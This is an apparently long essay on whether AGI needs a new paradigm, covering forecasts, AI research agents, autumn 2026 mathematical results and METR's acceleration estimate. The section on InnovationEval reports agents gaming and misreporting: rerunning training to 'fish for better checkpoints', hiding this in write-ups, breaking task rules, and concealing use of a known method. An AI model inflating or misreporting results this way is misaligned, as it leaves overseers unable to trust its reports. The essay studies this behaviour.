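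Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, is best known for betting on scale. In 2023 he said that if language models disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be poor reliability. In late 2025 he said that AI was back in an era of research, a claim Lambert now considers a little early but basically right. Sutskever argued that models generalise much worse than people do. They need far more examples to learn something, and they can excel at a benchmark yet make silly mistakes in ordinary work. He described the problem in more detail than his solution, so it is unclear whether he thinks what is missing is an architecture, a training signal or something else.

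Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the missing piece is continual learning. A person can study a new subject for years and build each insight on the last. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so anything it works out later has to fit into notes or the text it is currently reading. Byrnes doubts that further training can turn a model that learned by imitating text into a true continual learner.

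Companies may also have commercial reasons for keeping the parameters fixed. If every customer's copy kept learning, a company would have to maintain thousands of different models, and each customer would have to start again when a new version came out a few months later. If these reasons explain why the parameters stay fixed, continual learning might arrive soon after it became worth paying for.

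These four disagree about what is missing, which weakens the case for any one of their proposals. Their disagreement is weaker evidence against the claim that something is missing, because people often notice that a method is failing before they know how to fix it.

### Short of ideas or short of tests

One way to approach the question is to imagine that researchers receive an AI textbook from the future. If they could code its best design and train it on today's chips within weeks, they must have lacked knowledge, not hardware. If the design needed a thousand times as much compute as anyone has, they would still have to wait for chips.

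People have used this thought experiment to argue that AI is limited by ideas. But researchers can lack knowledge for different reasons. Suppose promising ideas are rare in Ana's field but usually work, while Ben's field has plenty of them and nearly all fail. If each idea in a field works with probability p, a researcher there will need to try 1/p ideas on average to find one that works.

| | Ana | Ben |
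|---|---|---|
| Time to think of a promising idea | 4 years | 1 day |
| Chance that it works | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Time to test it | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Average wait for an idea that works | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |
| The same with tests ten times faster | 8.0 years | 1.3 years |
| The same with the textbook | 1 month | 2 weeks |

The textbook would save both Ana and Ben about eight years, so we can't use it to decide which field AI resembles. Faster tests would help Ben a lot but Ana hardly at all. Work on optimizers and training data looks much more like Ben's field, because many ideas that succeed in small models fail in large ones. The conceptual-bottleneck view amounts to the claim that paradigms come from work like Ana's.

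Faster tests might help even Ana indirectly. If they turned up enough surprising results to halve the time between her ideas, her average wait would fall to about four years. That effect is uncertain, since the ether experiments gave physicists a very surprising result in 1887 and they still waited 18 years for special relativity.

### Could researchers have invented the transformer in 2015?

Douglas has a half-finished blog post on how people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and Patel has summarised some of the argument. Attention lets a network look back at all the words in a passage and give more weight to the relevant ones. Well before 2017, many researchers saw it as a way to carry information across long texts and to do more of the training in parallel.

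*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reports that the best translation systems of the time already used attention to connect the part that read the original sentence with the part that wrote the translation. Both parts still processed words with recurrence, which handles them one at a time, as in an LSTM, or with convolutions, which look at a few neighbouring words at a time. The transformer dropped recurrence and convolutions and relied on attention alone.

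Researchers could have trained the transformer on chips sold years earlier. The paper's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips from 2016. By the paper's estimates of chip speed, eight of Nvidia's K40 chips, which went on sale in 2013, would have taken about nine days, which a university group could have managed. Researchers also had a way to recognise success, because translation had a standard score, BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The transformer beat the best previous English-to-German systems by more than two BLEU points.

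So for perhaps two years, researchers had the chips, the test and most of the parts, but had not yet decided to drop recurrence. That is good evidence that a missing idea can delay progress, though two years is short compared with the decades of basic research that some people fear AGI may need.

Faster experiments might not have shortened the delay. Researchers often remove one component of a system to see whether it matters, and someone who could run many quick experiments might have tried removing the recurrence. The first result would probably have been poor, because attention on its own treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and can't easily distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The transformer also needed added information about each word's position. A search that changed one thing at a time could have missed the combination of removing recurrence and adding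 position, while a search that tried pairs of changes would have needed many more tests.

The whole argument also benefits from hindsight. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, an outline for a tutorial on the writer Gwern's website, goes from simple word counts to the full transformer in sensible steps, each fixing a weakness in the one before. It presents this as an imaginary history and says the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. One of the steps, the MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021, four years after the transformer. According to the outline, even the most important step isn't obvious. In that step, the model computes a separate set of weights for each word, based on how relevant every other word in the passage is to it. Even after following all the steps, a reader wouldn't guess that a large transformer can learn a new task from a few examples in its input.

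The transformer also shows that researchers can find a new paradigm while working on an ordinary benchmark, as long as somebody tries the right thing. Its inventors wanted better translations, and the design turned out to work for general text and images too. Patel makes the same point about reasoning models, which developers first tested on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

### Ideas that came before the hardware

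Other ideas arrived too early. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weight programmers, in which one network learns to change the connections of another as new input comes in. *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* describes his work as an early approach fundamentally similar to modern transformers, and researchers have since shown that one version of it is equivalent to a simplified form of attention.

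Schmidhuber could not have found out what such a network does at scale. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations. The fastest supercomputers of 1991 could do roughly 20 billion a second, so one of them would have needed more than 60 years to run the experiments. There was also no web to collect billions of words from.

LeCun's own work is a clearer example. In 1989 he and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from about 7,300 images. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with the same basic approach, after training on 1.2 million photographs with two graphics chips. Its developers had also improved the method, but those improvements would have achieved much less without the photographs and the chips.

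| Idea | When somebody had it | When it could work well | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | About 2012 | Chips and labelled photographs |
| Fast weight programmers | 1991 | 2010s | Chips and text |
| Transformer | 2017 | About 2015, in Douglas's view | The idea |

Hardware and data caused much longer delays in these cases than missing ideas did. Tools for testing designs faster on 1990s computers would still not have produced AlexNet. Today's researchers have far more compute, so they are less likely to miss a good idea because of hardware limits, and ideas that failed in the past may be worth trying again.

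But early ideas can get lost. By the time the chips were ready, few people were thinking about Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers, and the translation researchers who developed the transformer had to find a similar idea by a different route.

We can't use the table to estimate how long a missing idea might hold AI back, because it contains only ideas that somebody eventually had. An insight that AI has needed since 1990 but nobody has found won't appear in any history of the field. We can say that the transformer may have been two years late only because someone did invent it.

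### How long the next paradigm might take

Alexander (2026) returned to the subject in May with *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, this time supposing that language models can't become AGI and asking how long it would take to find something that can. LeCun and Marcus mostly object to language models and transformers, not to neural networks as such, so Alexander thinks AGI may need one more advance about as big as the transformer, or at most about as big as deep learning.

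He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects about nine more years before the next advance of that size. For an advance the size of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of about 16 years. He puts the chance that the transformer will have a successor within three years at 25 per cent, and gives the same chance for deep learning within five.

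These numbers follow from one assumption, that we are looking at a random moment in the paradigm's reign. Let a be its age and T the time it has left. The fraction of its reign that has passed is a/(a + T), and if our moment is random, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t when the fraction is below a/(a + t), so:

Chance of waiting longer than t = a/(a + t)

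The median wait is the t at which this chance is one-half, which is t = a. The chance of success reaches 25 per cent when the chance of waiting longer falls to three-quarters, at t = a/3, or 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. By the same formula, the transformer's successor has a 25 per cent chance of taking more than 27 years and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 81.

Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no excuse to put off worrying about AGI, since three to five years is about as long as many people who believe in language models expect AGI to take. The formula supports that conclusion, but it also supports the view that there is a substantial chance of waiting until the 2050s. Alexander spends less time on this later half of the distribution.

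### If AGI needs more than one paradigm

The estimate changes little if we replace Lindy's law with a constant rate of one new paradigm every nine years. The chance of at least one within t years is then 1 − e<sup>−t/9</sup>, or 28 per cent for three years. The chance of at least two is 1 − e<sup>−t/9</sup>(1 + t/9), or about 4 per cent for the same three years.

Lindy's law and the constant rate are closely related. Suppose paradigms arrive at a constant rate λ, but we don't know λ and start by considering every value equally likely. Nine years without a successor then make high rates less plausible, in proportion to e<sup>−9λ</sup>. If we average over all the rates with those weights, the chance of waiting longer than t is:

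∫ 9e<sup>−9λ</sup> e<sup>−λt</sup> dλ = 9/(9 + t)

This is Alexander's formula again. The tail is long because the true rate may be very low. The same averaging gives the chance of at least k new paradigms within t years as (t/(9 + t))<sup>k</sup>, so requiring one more paradigm multiplies the chance by t/(9 + t).

| Within | One needed, Lindy's law | Two needed, Lindy's law | One needed, constant rate | Two needed, constant rate |
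|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 6% | 28% | 4% |
| 10 years | 53% | 28% | 67% | 30% |
| 27 years | 75% | 56% | 95% | 80% |

Over the next three years, the number of paradigms AGI needs matters much more than which formula we use. Sceptics often have several in mind. Marcus said that any one of the challenges LeCun listed in 2022 might require an innovation radical enough to count as a paradigm shift. Other sceptics have listed planning, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalisation and reliability as separate unsolved problems. If each had an independent 25 per cent chance of being solved within three years, the chance of solving all six would be about 1 in 4,000.

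But the problems are probably not independent. A system that generalised as well as a person would need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes, so one idea might solve half the problems. Deep learning did something like this in the 2010s, when it overtook separate, specialised methods in image recognition, speech and translation. Ordinary engineering may also solve some of the problems. Models have become much more reliable at programming since 2022 with the same basic architecture.

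### Which past advances to count

Alexander lists six landmark discoveries: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. His rule gives very different waits for the last five.

| Advance of the same size as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait |
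|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Human feedback | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The answer therefore depends mostly on the size of the missing advance, which we can't determine from the list. If Byrnes is right that continual learning requires a different kind of training from the start, the missing advance may be larger than the transformer. But nine years is too long if a change in training like the one behind reasoning models would be enough.

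Alexander chose the entries in hindsight from the discoveries that led to language models, so every one of them turned out to be important. Somebody making a list in 1985 would probably have included expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, and might have expected them to lead to AGI. The list also leaves out backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with several layers and became popular in 1986. Including it would split the 43-year gap between the perceptron and deep learning.

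That gap matters because Alexander suggests that the time between advances usually stays about the same, because growing numbers of researchers make up for easy discoveries running out. The last four gaps on his list are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They have probably shrunk both because advances of equal size are coming faster and because the list includes smaller ones that stand out only because they are recent. Human feedback and long reasoning improved transformers without replacing them, and a list written in 2050 might leave out one of these two advances.

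Research effort has also grown quickly. If it has risen by 20 per cent a year since 2017, the nine years of work since then equal about 4.4 years at today's level. If we apply Lindy's law to effort instead of calendar time, and the growth continues, there is a 25 per cent chance of a successor to the transformer within 1.3 years, and the median wait is 3.2 years. Alexander regards his own figures as an upper bound because effort is growing. That holds only if the next paradigm is not much harder to find than the last one. The calculation would also have to change if most of the new researchers were only refining the current paradigm.

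### Do AI companies have replacements ready?

Alexander also suggests the wait could be much shorter still. He thinks AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If those improvements stopped, he expects the companies would spend a few months trying the proposals "they already have lying around", and progress would continue from where it left off.

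This doesn't fit well with his nine-year median. If somebody already has a good replacement in their files, Lindy's law greatly overstates the delay. If nobody has thought of one, a few months of searching won't be enough. The claim that companies have neglected the search helps his case a little, because nine years without a successor are weaker evidence that one is hard to find if few people were looking.

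Companies have alternatives to the standard transformer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites Jamba and Qwen3-Next, which combine attention with state-space models, networks that carry forward a compact summary as an LSTM does. These hybrids process text about three times as fast. But they still learn mainly by predicting the next word, and like other language models, they have fixed parameters once trained, so they don't supply what LeCun or Byrnes thinks is missing.

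OpenAI seems to believe there are more architectural ideas to find. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, away from Google to lead its research on architectures, as 凤凰网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reported. The hire suggests that companies will look for new architectures before the old ones stop improving, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI already has a promising successor to the transformer or is still looking for one.

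Some proposals that companies have set aside may also be better than they look. Researchers largely gave up on generative adversarial networks because training was unstable, but later versions worked well at a larger scale. Researchers could easily abandon a new paradigm too early as well, because its first version has to compete with transformers that thousands of people have spent nine years improving. Today's chips and software also suit transformers particularly well.

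Even a successful idea takes time to become a product. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander argues that most of that time went into building larger models, and companies already have the compute for those. If a new paradigm could use the same chips and data, the delay might be a year or so. LeCun's approach might take longer, since a system that learns from the consequences of its actions needs recordings of actions and their results, which are much scarcer on the web than text. Adding two years to Alexander's estimate for a transformer-sized advance would move the 25 per cent point from three years to five.

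## Whether AI systems can supply new research ideas

Tests that run ten times faster would hardly help Ana, the imaginary researcher who needs four years to think of each promising idea. Having equally good ideas ten times as often would cut her average wait for one that works from 8.2 years to about one year. AI could therefore bring the next paradigm much closer, but only if it can invent methods as well as test them.

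Researchers have long expected AI to be better at testing ideas than at thinking of them. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AI agents have since become good enough at engineering for people to hand them whole research projects. But it is hard to tell whether an agent's idea is new or remembered from its training data, which include most published ideas.

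### Matching a discovery the models had not seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids this problem by using a human discovery published too recently to be in a model's training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training models after pretraining.

In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming, the model writes a program, a computer tests it, and the whole attempt gets one score. The score doesn't show which of several hundred words caused a failure. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from, a problem that *Test-Time Self-Distillation* describes for tasks with only right and wrong answers. But a failed program often produces an error message. SDPO adds that message to what the model sees and recalculates how likely each word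 of the attempt should have been. The better-informed model then acts as a teacher for the original one. In simplified form, the training signal for each word is:

Signal = ln p(word | task and feedback) − ln p(word | task)

Suppose the model gave a faulty word a probability of 60 per cent when it wrote the program, but only 5 per cent once it has the error message. The signal is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes the word less likely. A word whose probability stays at 60 per cent gets a signal of zero, so the model can learn which part of a failed attempt to change.

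Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. They asked each agent to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from thinking of ideas to deciding when to stop. If the chips were H100s, the allowance was about 80 times the compute used for all the experiments in the transformer paper, though it would cover fewer experiments on today's larger models.

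Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the gain from SDPO, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar elapsed times and excluded gains made by breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

### How the agents inflated their results

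Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Keeping the best score, rather than averaging the runs to reduce random error, makes that error look like a gain. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean, so a useless method can appear to work.

The agents' records show that both had recognised this as a way to inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

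Whatever the cause, it reduces the value of the agents' work, because somebody has to check every claimed discovery. A company that runs a thousand such agents will get a thousand write-ups. A second agent could do some of the checking, but only if it is more reliable than the first.

### Having an idea and making it work

While Owen and Bye were finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye tested two of these models and also gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

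| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of the gain from SDPO, after adjustments |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Highest score, using a partial copy of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, then gave up after several negative experiments |
| Fable 5 | Full text | Still below the original paper's score |

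GPT-6 Astra searched its starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its write-up. None of the models matched the original paper, so carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck even when the agent doesn't have to invent it.

This also makes the first result harder to interpret. An agent that can't get SDPO to work from a description might think of an equally good method, code it badly and discard it. The agents didn't deliver a comparable innovation, but their low scores don't establish whether they lacked good ideas or failed to recognise one.

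Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found signs that difficulty recognising good ideas is a large part of what holds AI agents back. They gave agents six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review what the agents produced. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human help. According to Nature Portfolio's account on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), the reviewers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

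Some of the research directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers. But the agents quickly rejected these ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data, and dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day. When automated reviews found weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their papers and carried on in the same direction. They also spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. The task had no score, which may explain why the agents did not game one.

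The two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the full paper, reports the same failures with a second model and different supporting software. Its authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or committed themselves too early.

### What one target and a few runs leave open

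InnovationEval has covered only one target so far, and runs of the same agent can end very differently. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that independent runs on the same task often levelled off at different scores and stayed there even with much more compute. The agents kept trying variations on similar solutions. Papailiopoulos therefore made several copies of an agent at intervals, let each keep its files but start with an empty conversation, and continued from the copy that scored best. Over 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 66 per cent compared with a single run with the same compute, and it beat picking the best of several separate runs by 44 per cent. The same model might do considerably better on InnovationEval if people organised its work differently.

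The comparison with SDPO is also harsh, because SDPO became the target after it had succeeded, and Owen and Bye compared the agents with the published result rather than with human researchers given the same task and budget. Many good researchers would probably fail that test too. To find out whether AI is worse than people at inventing methods, Epoch AI would need a human comparison group and more targets.

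A broader test produced similar results in November 2026. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five AI models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges. The models, run as agents, had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

### Automated searches that did improve methods

Agents do much better when people give them a reliable score and accept any improvement. Anthropic tried this on a problem in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's imperfect answers. The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

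Gap recovered = (score with the method − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents recovered 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers were tuning known methods, but the improvement is far too large for that alone to explain.

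In October 2026 a team at Meta published *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes population evolution, a method for searching over AI model designs. GPT-5.5 proposes a change to a model's code, the system trains the changed model, and the result guides the next proposal. Five searches run at once on different data. When one finds a promising change, the system tests it on the other four and saves all the results, including failures, in a shared record.

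Each candidate's score is its gain over a fixed reference model:

Relative gain = (candidate's score − reference score) / reference score

The sign is reversed for measures where lower is better, such as prediction error. In the search for better ways to pretrain a 185-million-parameter language model, each candidate had to pass four stages.

| Stage | Share of the training data | Gain required |
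|---|---|---|
| Original search | 2% or 5% | 2% |
| Tests on the other four searches' data | 2% or 5% | 1% on at least two |
| Intermediate tests | Two sets of about 10% | 2% on both |
| Full training | 100% | 1% |

The five searches made 500 proposals in total. Thirty-nine full training attempts followed, and 13 candidates succeeded. With the same total compute, searches that trained every candidate on the full data made only 70 attempts, and none succeeded. Meta does not disclose exactly how much compute a complete run took, but it was thousands of GPU-hours, on the same scale as one agent's budget in InnovationEval.

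The best candidate raised accuracy from 40.25 to 41.25 per cent of test questions, a relative gain of 2.48 per cent. It averages the model's saved parameters over roughly the last fifth of training, which refines a technique from 2018. One search found that averaging helped, and a later one found a better point in training to start it. The later version did slightly worse than its immediate predecessor on the small data set but better after full training, so small tests can mislead automated searches too. The other successful designs changed the Muon optimizer or the way the model tracks word order. GPT-5.5 combined and adjusted known techniques but did not propose anything like a replacement for the transformer.

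The search for better reinforcement-learning methods shows that such gains can be fragile. Its best result was a 32 per cent improvement, but that meant solving 15 of 408 programming problems instead of about 11. Two methods that had succeeded in a later, larger test did no better than the original on 632 new problems. The better of the two solved 146 on average, and the original 147. Peng and colleagues report only one complete run of each search, so another run might have found something better or worse.

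Designs for recommending videos transferred better. On a new data set, the unmodified system's predictions of viewing time were off by an average of 14.73 seconds, and the discovered designs reduced this to about 14.5 seconds. Small gains like this can be valuable to a company with billions of users. They come from the kind of research done in Ben's imaginary field, where ideas are plentiful and most fail.

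### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can do more than adjust existing methods. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

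OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what people contributed. The researchers chose the problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. They also encouraged different approaches, used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights, and passed these between groups.

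The agents found the argument itself. About 10,000 of them worked at once in the successful group, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

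Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The rumour had come from work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the viscosity-free problem. OpenAI says none of its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even without such data, the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to think this was a good time to try.

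The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, announcing that he had proved it with Claude. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge guided the approach at first, then found that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge, a professional mathematician, both chose the problem and contributed to the argument.

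People seem to have contributed less to the work on the invariant subspace problem. A matrix of complex numbers always has at least one direction that it only stretches or rotates in place. The problem is whether something similar holds for every well-behaved operator in a space with infinitely many dimensions. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer checks.

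These proofs show that a language model can produce an argument that experts had failed to find for decades, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted in 2024. In all three cases, though, people had asked the question long before and agreed on what would count as an answer.

### Proving things and asking questions

The proofs do not rebut Toby Ord's objection that AI has answered other people's questions but has shown little sign that it can ask powerful ones of its own or open up new fields of mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes a similar view from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought that the product of mathematics was "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

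Other mathematicians expect this gap to close. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of the subject. This forecast extrapolates from the speed of recent progress, and the autumn proofs support it only for the part of mathematics that Ord already concedes to AI.

Patel takes Ord's objection as evidence that the ability to ask powerful questions may matter less than people thought, since AI solved a famous problem without it. He thinks working through thousands of well-defined questions would be far more useful in machine learning than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want training recipes that work. This takes persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks AI is already good at both.

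Meta's search supports this. GPT-5.5 found a better time to start averaging parameters without needing a profound question, and a company could use the result at once. But most AI research lacks the certainty of formally checked mathematics. Once Lean verifies a proof, the result holds, whereas a training run gives a noisy estimate that may not hold for a larger model.

Mathematical agents can also explore many arguments without training a new model for each one. If 10,000 AI research agents each needed as much compute as an agent in InnovationEval, they would use 30 million GPU-hours, about 20 times as much as a large training run on 1,000 chips for two months. A company that applied OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes to AI research would soon run short of compute for experiments.

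### Which AI research problems have a cheap, reliable score

Patel's argument therefore depends on how many important problems in AI research have a score that is both cheap and hard to fool.

| Problem | Usual score | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same calculations faster | Running time | Low | Few, if the output stays the same |
| Improve an optimizer or a small model's design | Error in predicting new text | Low to moderate | The gain may disappear in a large model |
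| Choose better training data | Benchmark scores | Moderate | Depends on which skills the benchmarks test |
| Improve a large model after pretraining | Benchmark scores | High | Noise, and methods that game the test |
| Choose a research question | Experts' judgement | Weeks of people's time | Experts disagree |
| Find a new paradigm | Often none until an early version works | Unknown | Early versions may look worse than the old approach |

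The first row is the most favourable to Patel. Kirgis and colleagues also accept that AI agents can quickly make existing systems more efficient, because success is easy to verify, but they don't expect these gains alone to lead to explosive progress.

For pretraining, Patel proposes using the model's error on text it has not seen as the score. He considers this error to be what pretraining directly tries to reduce, which makes it a good score for comparing optimizers. It is less good for comparing training data, because much of the benefit of better data shows up only in benchmark scores. Patel replies that most of the progress in data has come from better filters and artificially generated text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in other subjects. AI agents could do that work too, but they would need benchmarks to judge the results, and benchmarks are easier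 to game.

A reliable score can also take a lot of compute to get. OpenRSI, a project that turns real model-development work into tests for AI agents, lists about 18,400 H100-hours for one run of its pretraining task, 20,900 for a post-training task and 5,800 for its image-generation task. One pretraining run would use six times the compute that an agent had for its whole project in InnovationEval. Problems like these are well defined, but a company can't let thousands of agents try every idea on them.

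Researchers can build tests that use less compute, as Meta did by first trying candidates on small parts of the data. Someone must judge which small results will hold on more data, and at Meta people did so by choosing the stages of testing and the gains required to advance. People have already built many such tests for work within today's paradigm, but nobody can build one for a new paradigm until they know what a promising small result would look like.

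### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of originality for AI systems. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Unlike most tests of originality, this one would have a clear score. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit as:

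Δφ = 6πGM / (c<sup>2</sup>a(1 − e<sup>2</sup>))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the result is about 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> radians per orbit. Over the 415 orbits in a century, this adds up to 43 arcseconds, which matches the observations. The formula has no number that the system could adjust to fit them.

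The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the year the training text ends. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and had used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Text up to 1911 would therefore include much of the question. In Patel's version the text stops at 1700, so the system would have to come up with the question too, and would lack the theory of electromagnetism, the geometry of curved spaces and the measurements of Mercury. Even a brilliant physicist might fail without those.

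Running the 1911 test twice might address Ord's objection better. In one version, the testers would ask for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity. In the other, they would ask only what in physics most needs explaining. A system that passed the first but not the second could solve a profound problem once somebody had posed it, which is roughly what the autumn proofs have shown in mathematics.

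The testers would have to exclude every later hint, including modern examples used to teach the system to follow instructions. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because people had written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from. A system trained on that text alone might reason too poorly for anyone to tell whether it lacked originality.

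## How much faster AI research has become since 2024

AI agents could speed up research a great deal by carrying out people's ideas faster, even if they never invent a paradigm. METR tried to measure how much this had happened at Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, it concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

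### How METR measured the pace

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models or ask to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

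Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It covers internal models as well as released ones. According to Globaia, a site that redraws published AI data as charts, scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
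|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice between them matters because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. When a model's score rises from 95 to 97 per cent, how much its ability has improved depends on how hard the last few questions are.

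METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would overstate their past progress and understate the recent acceleration.

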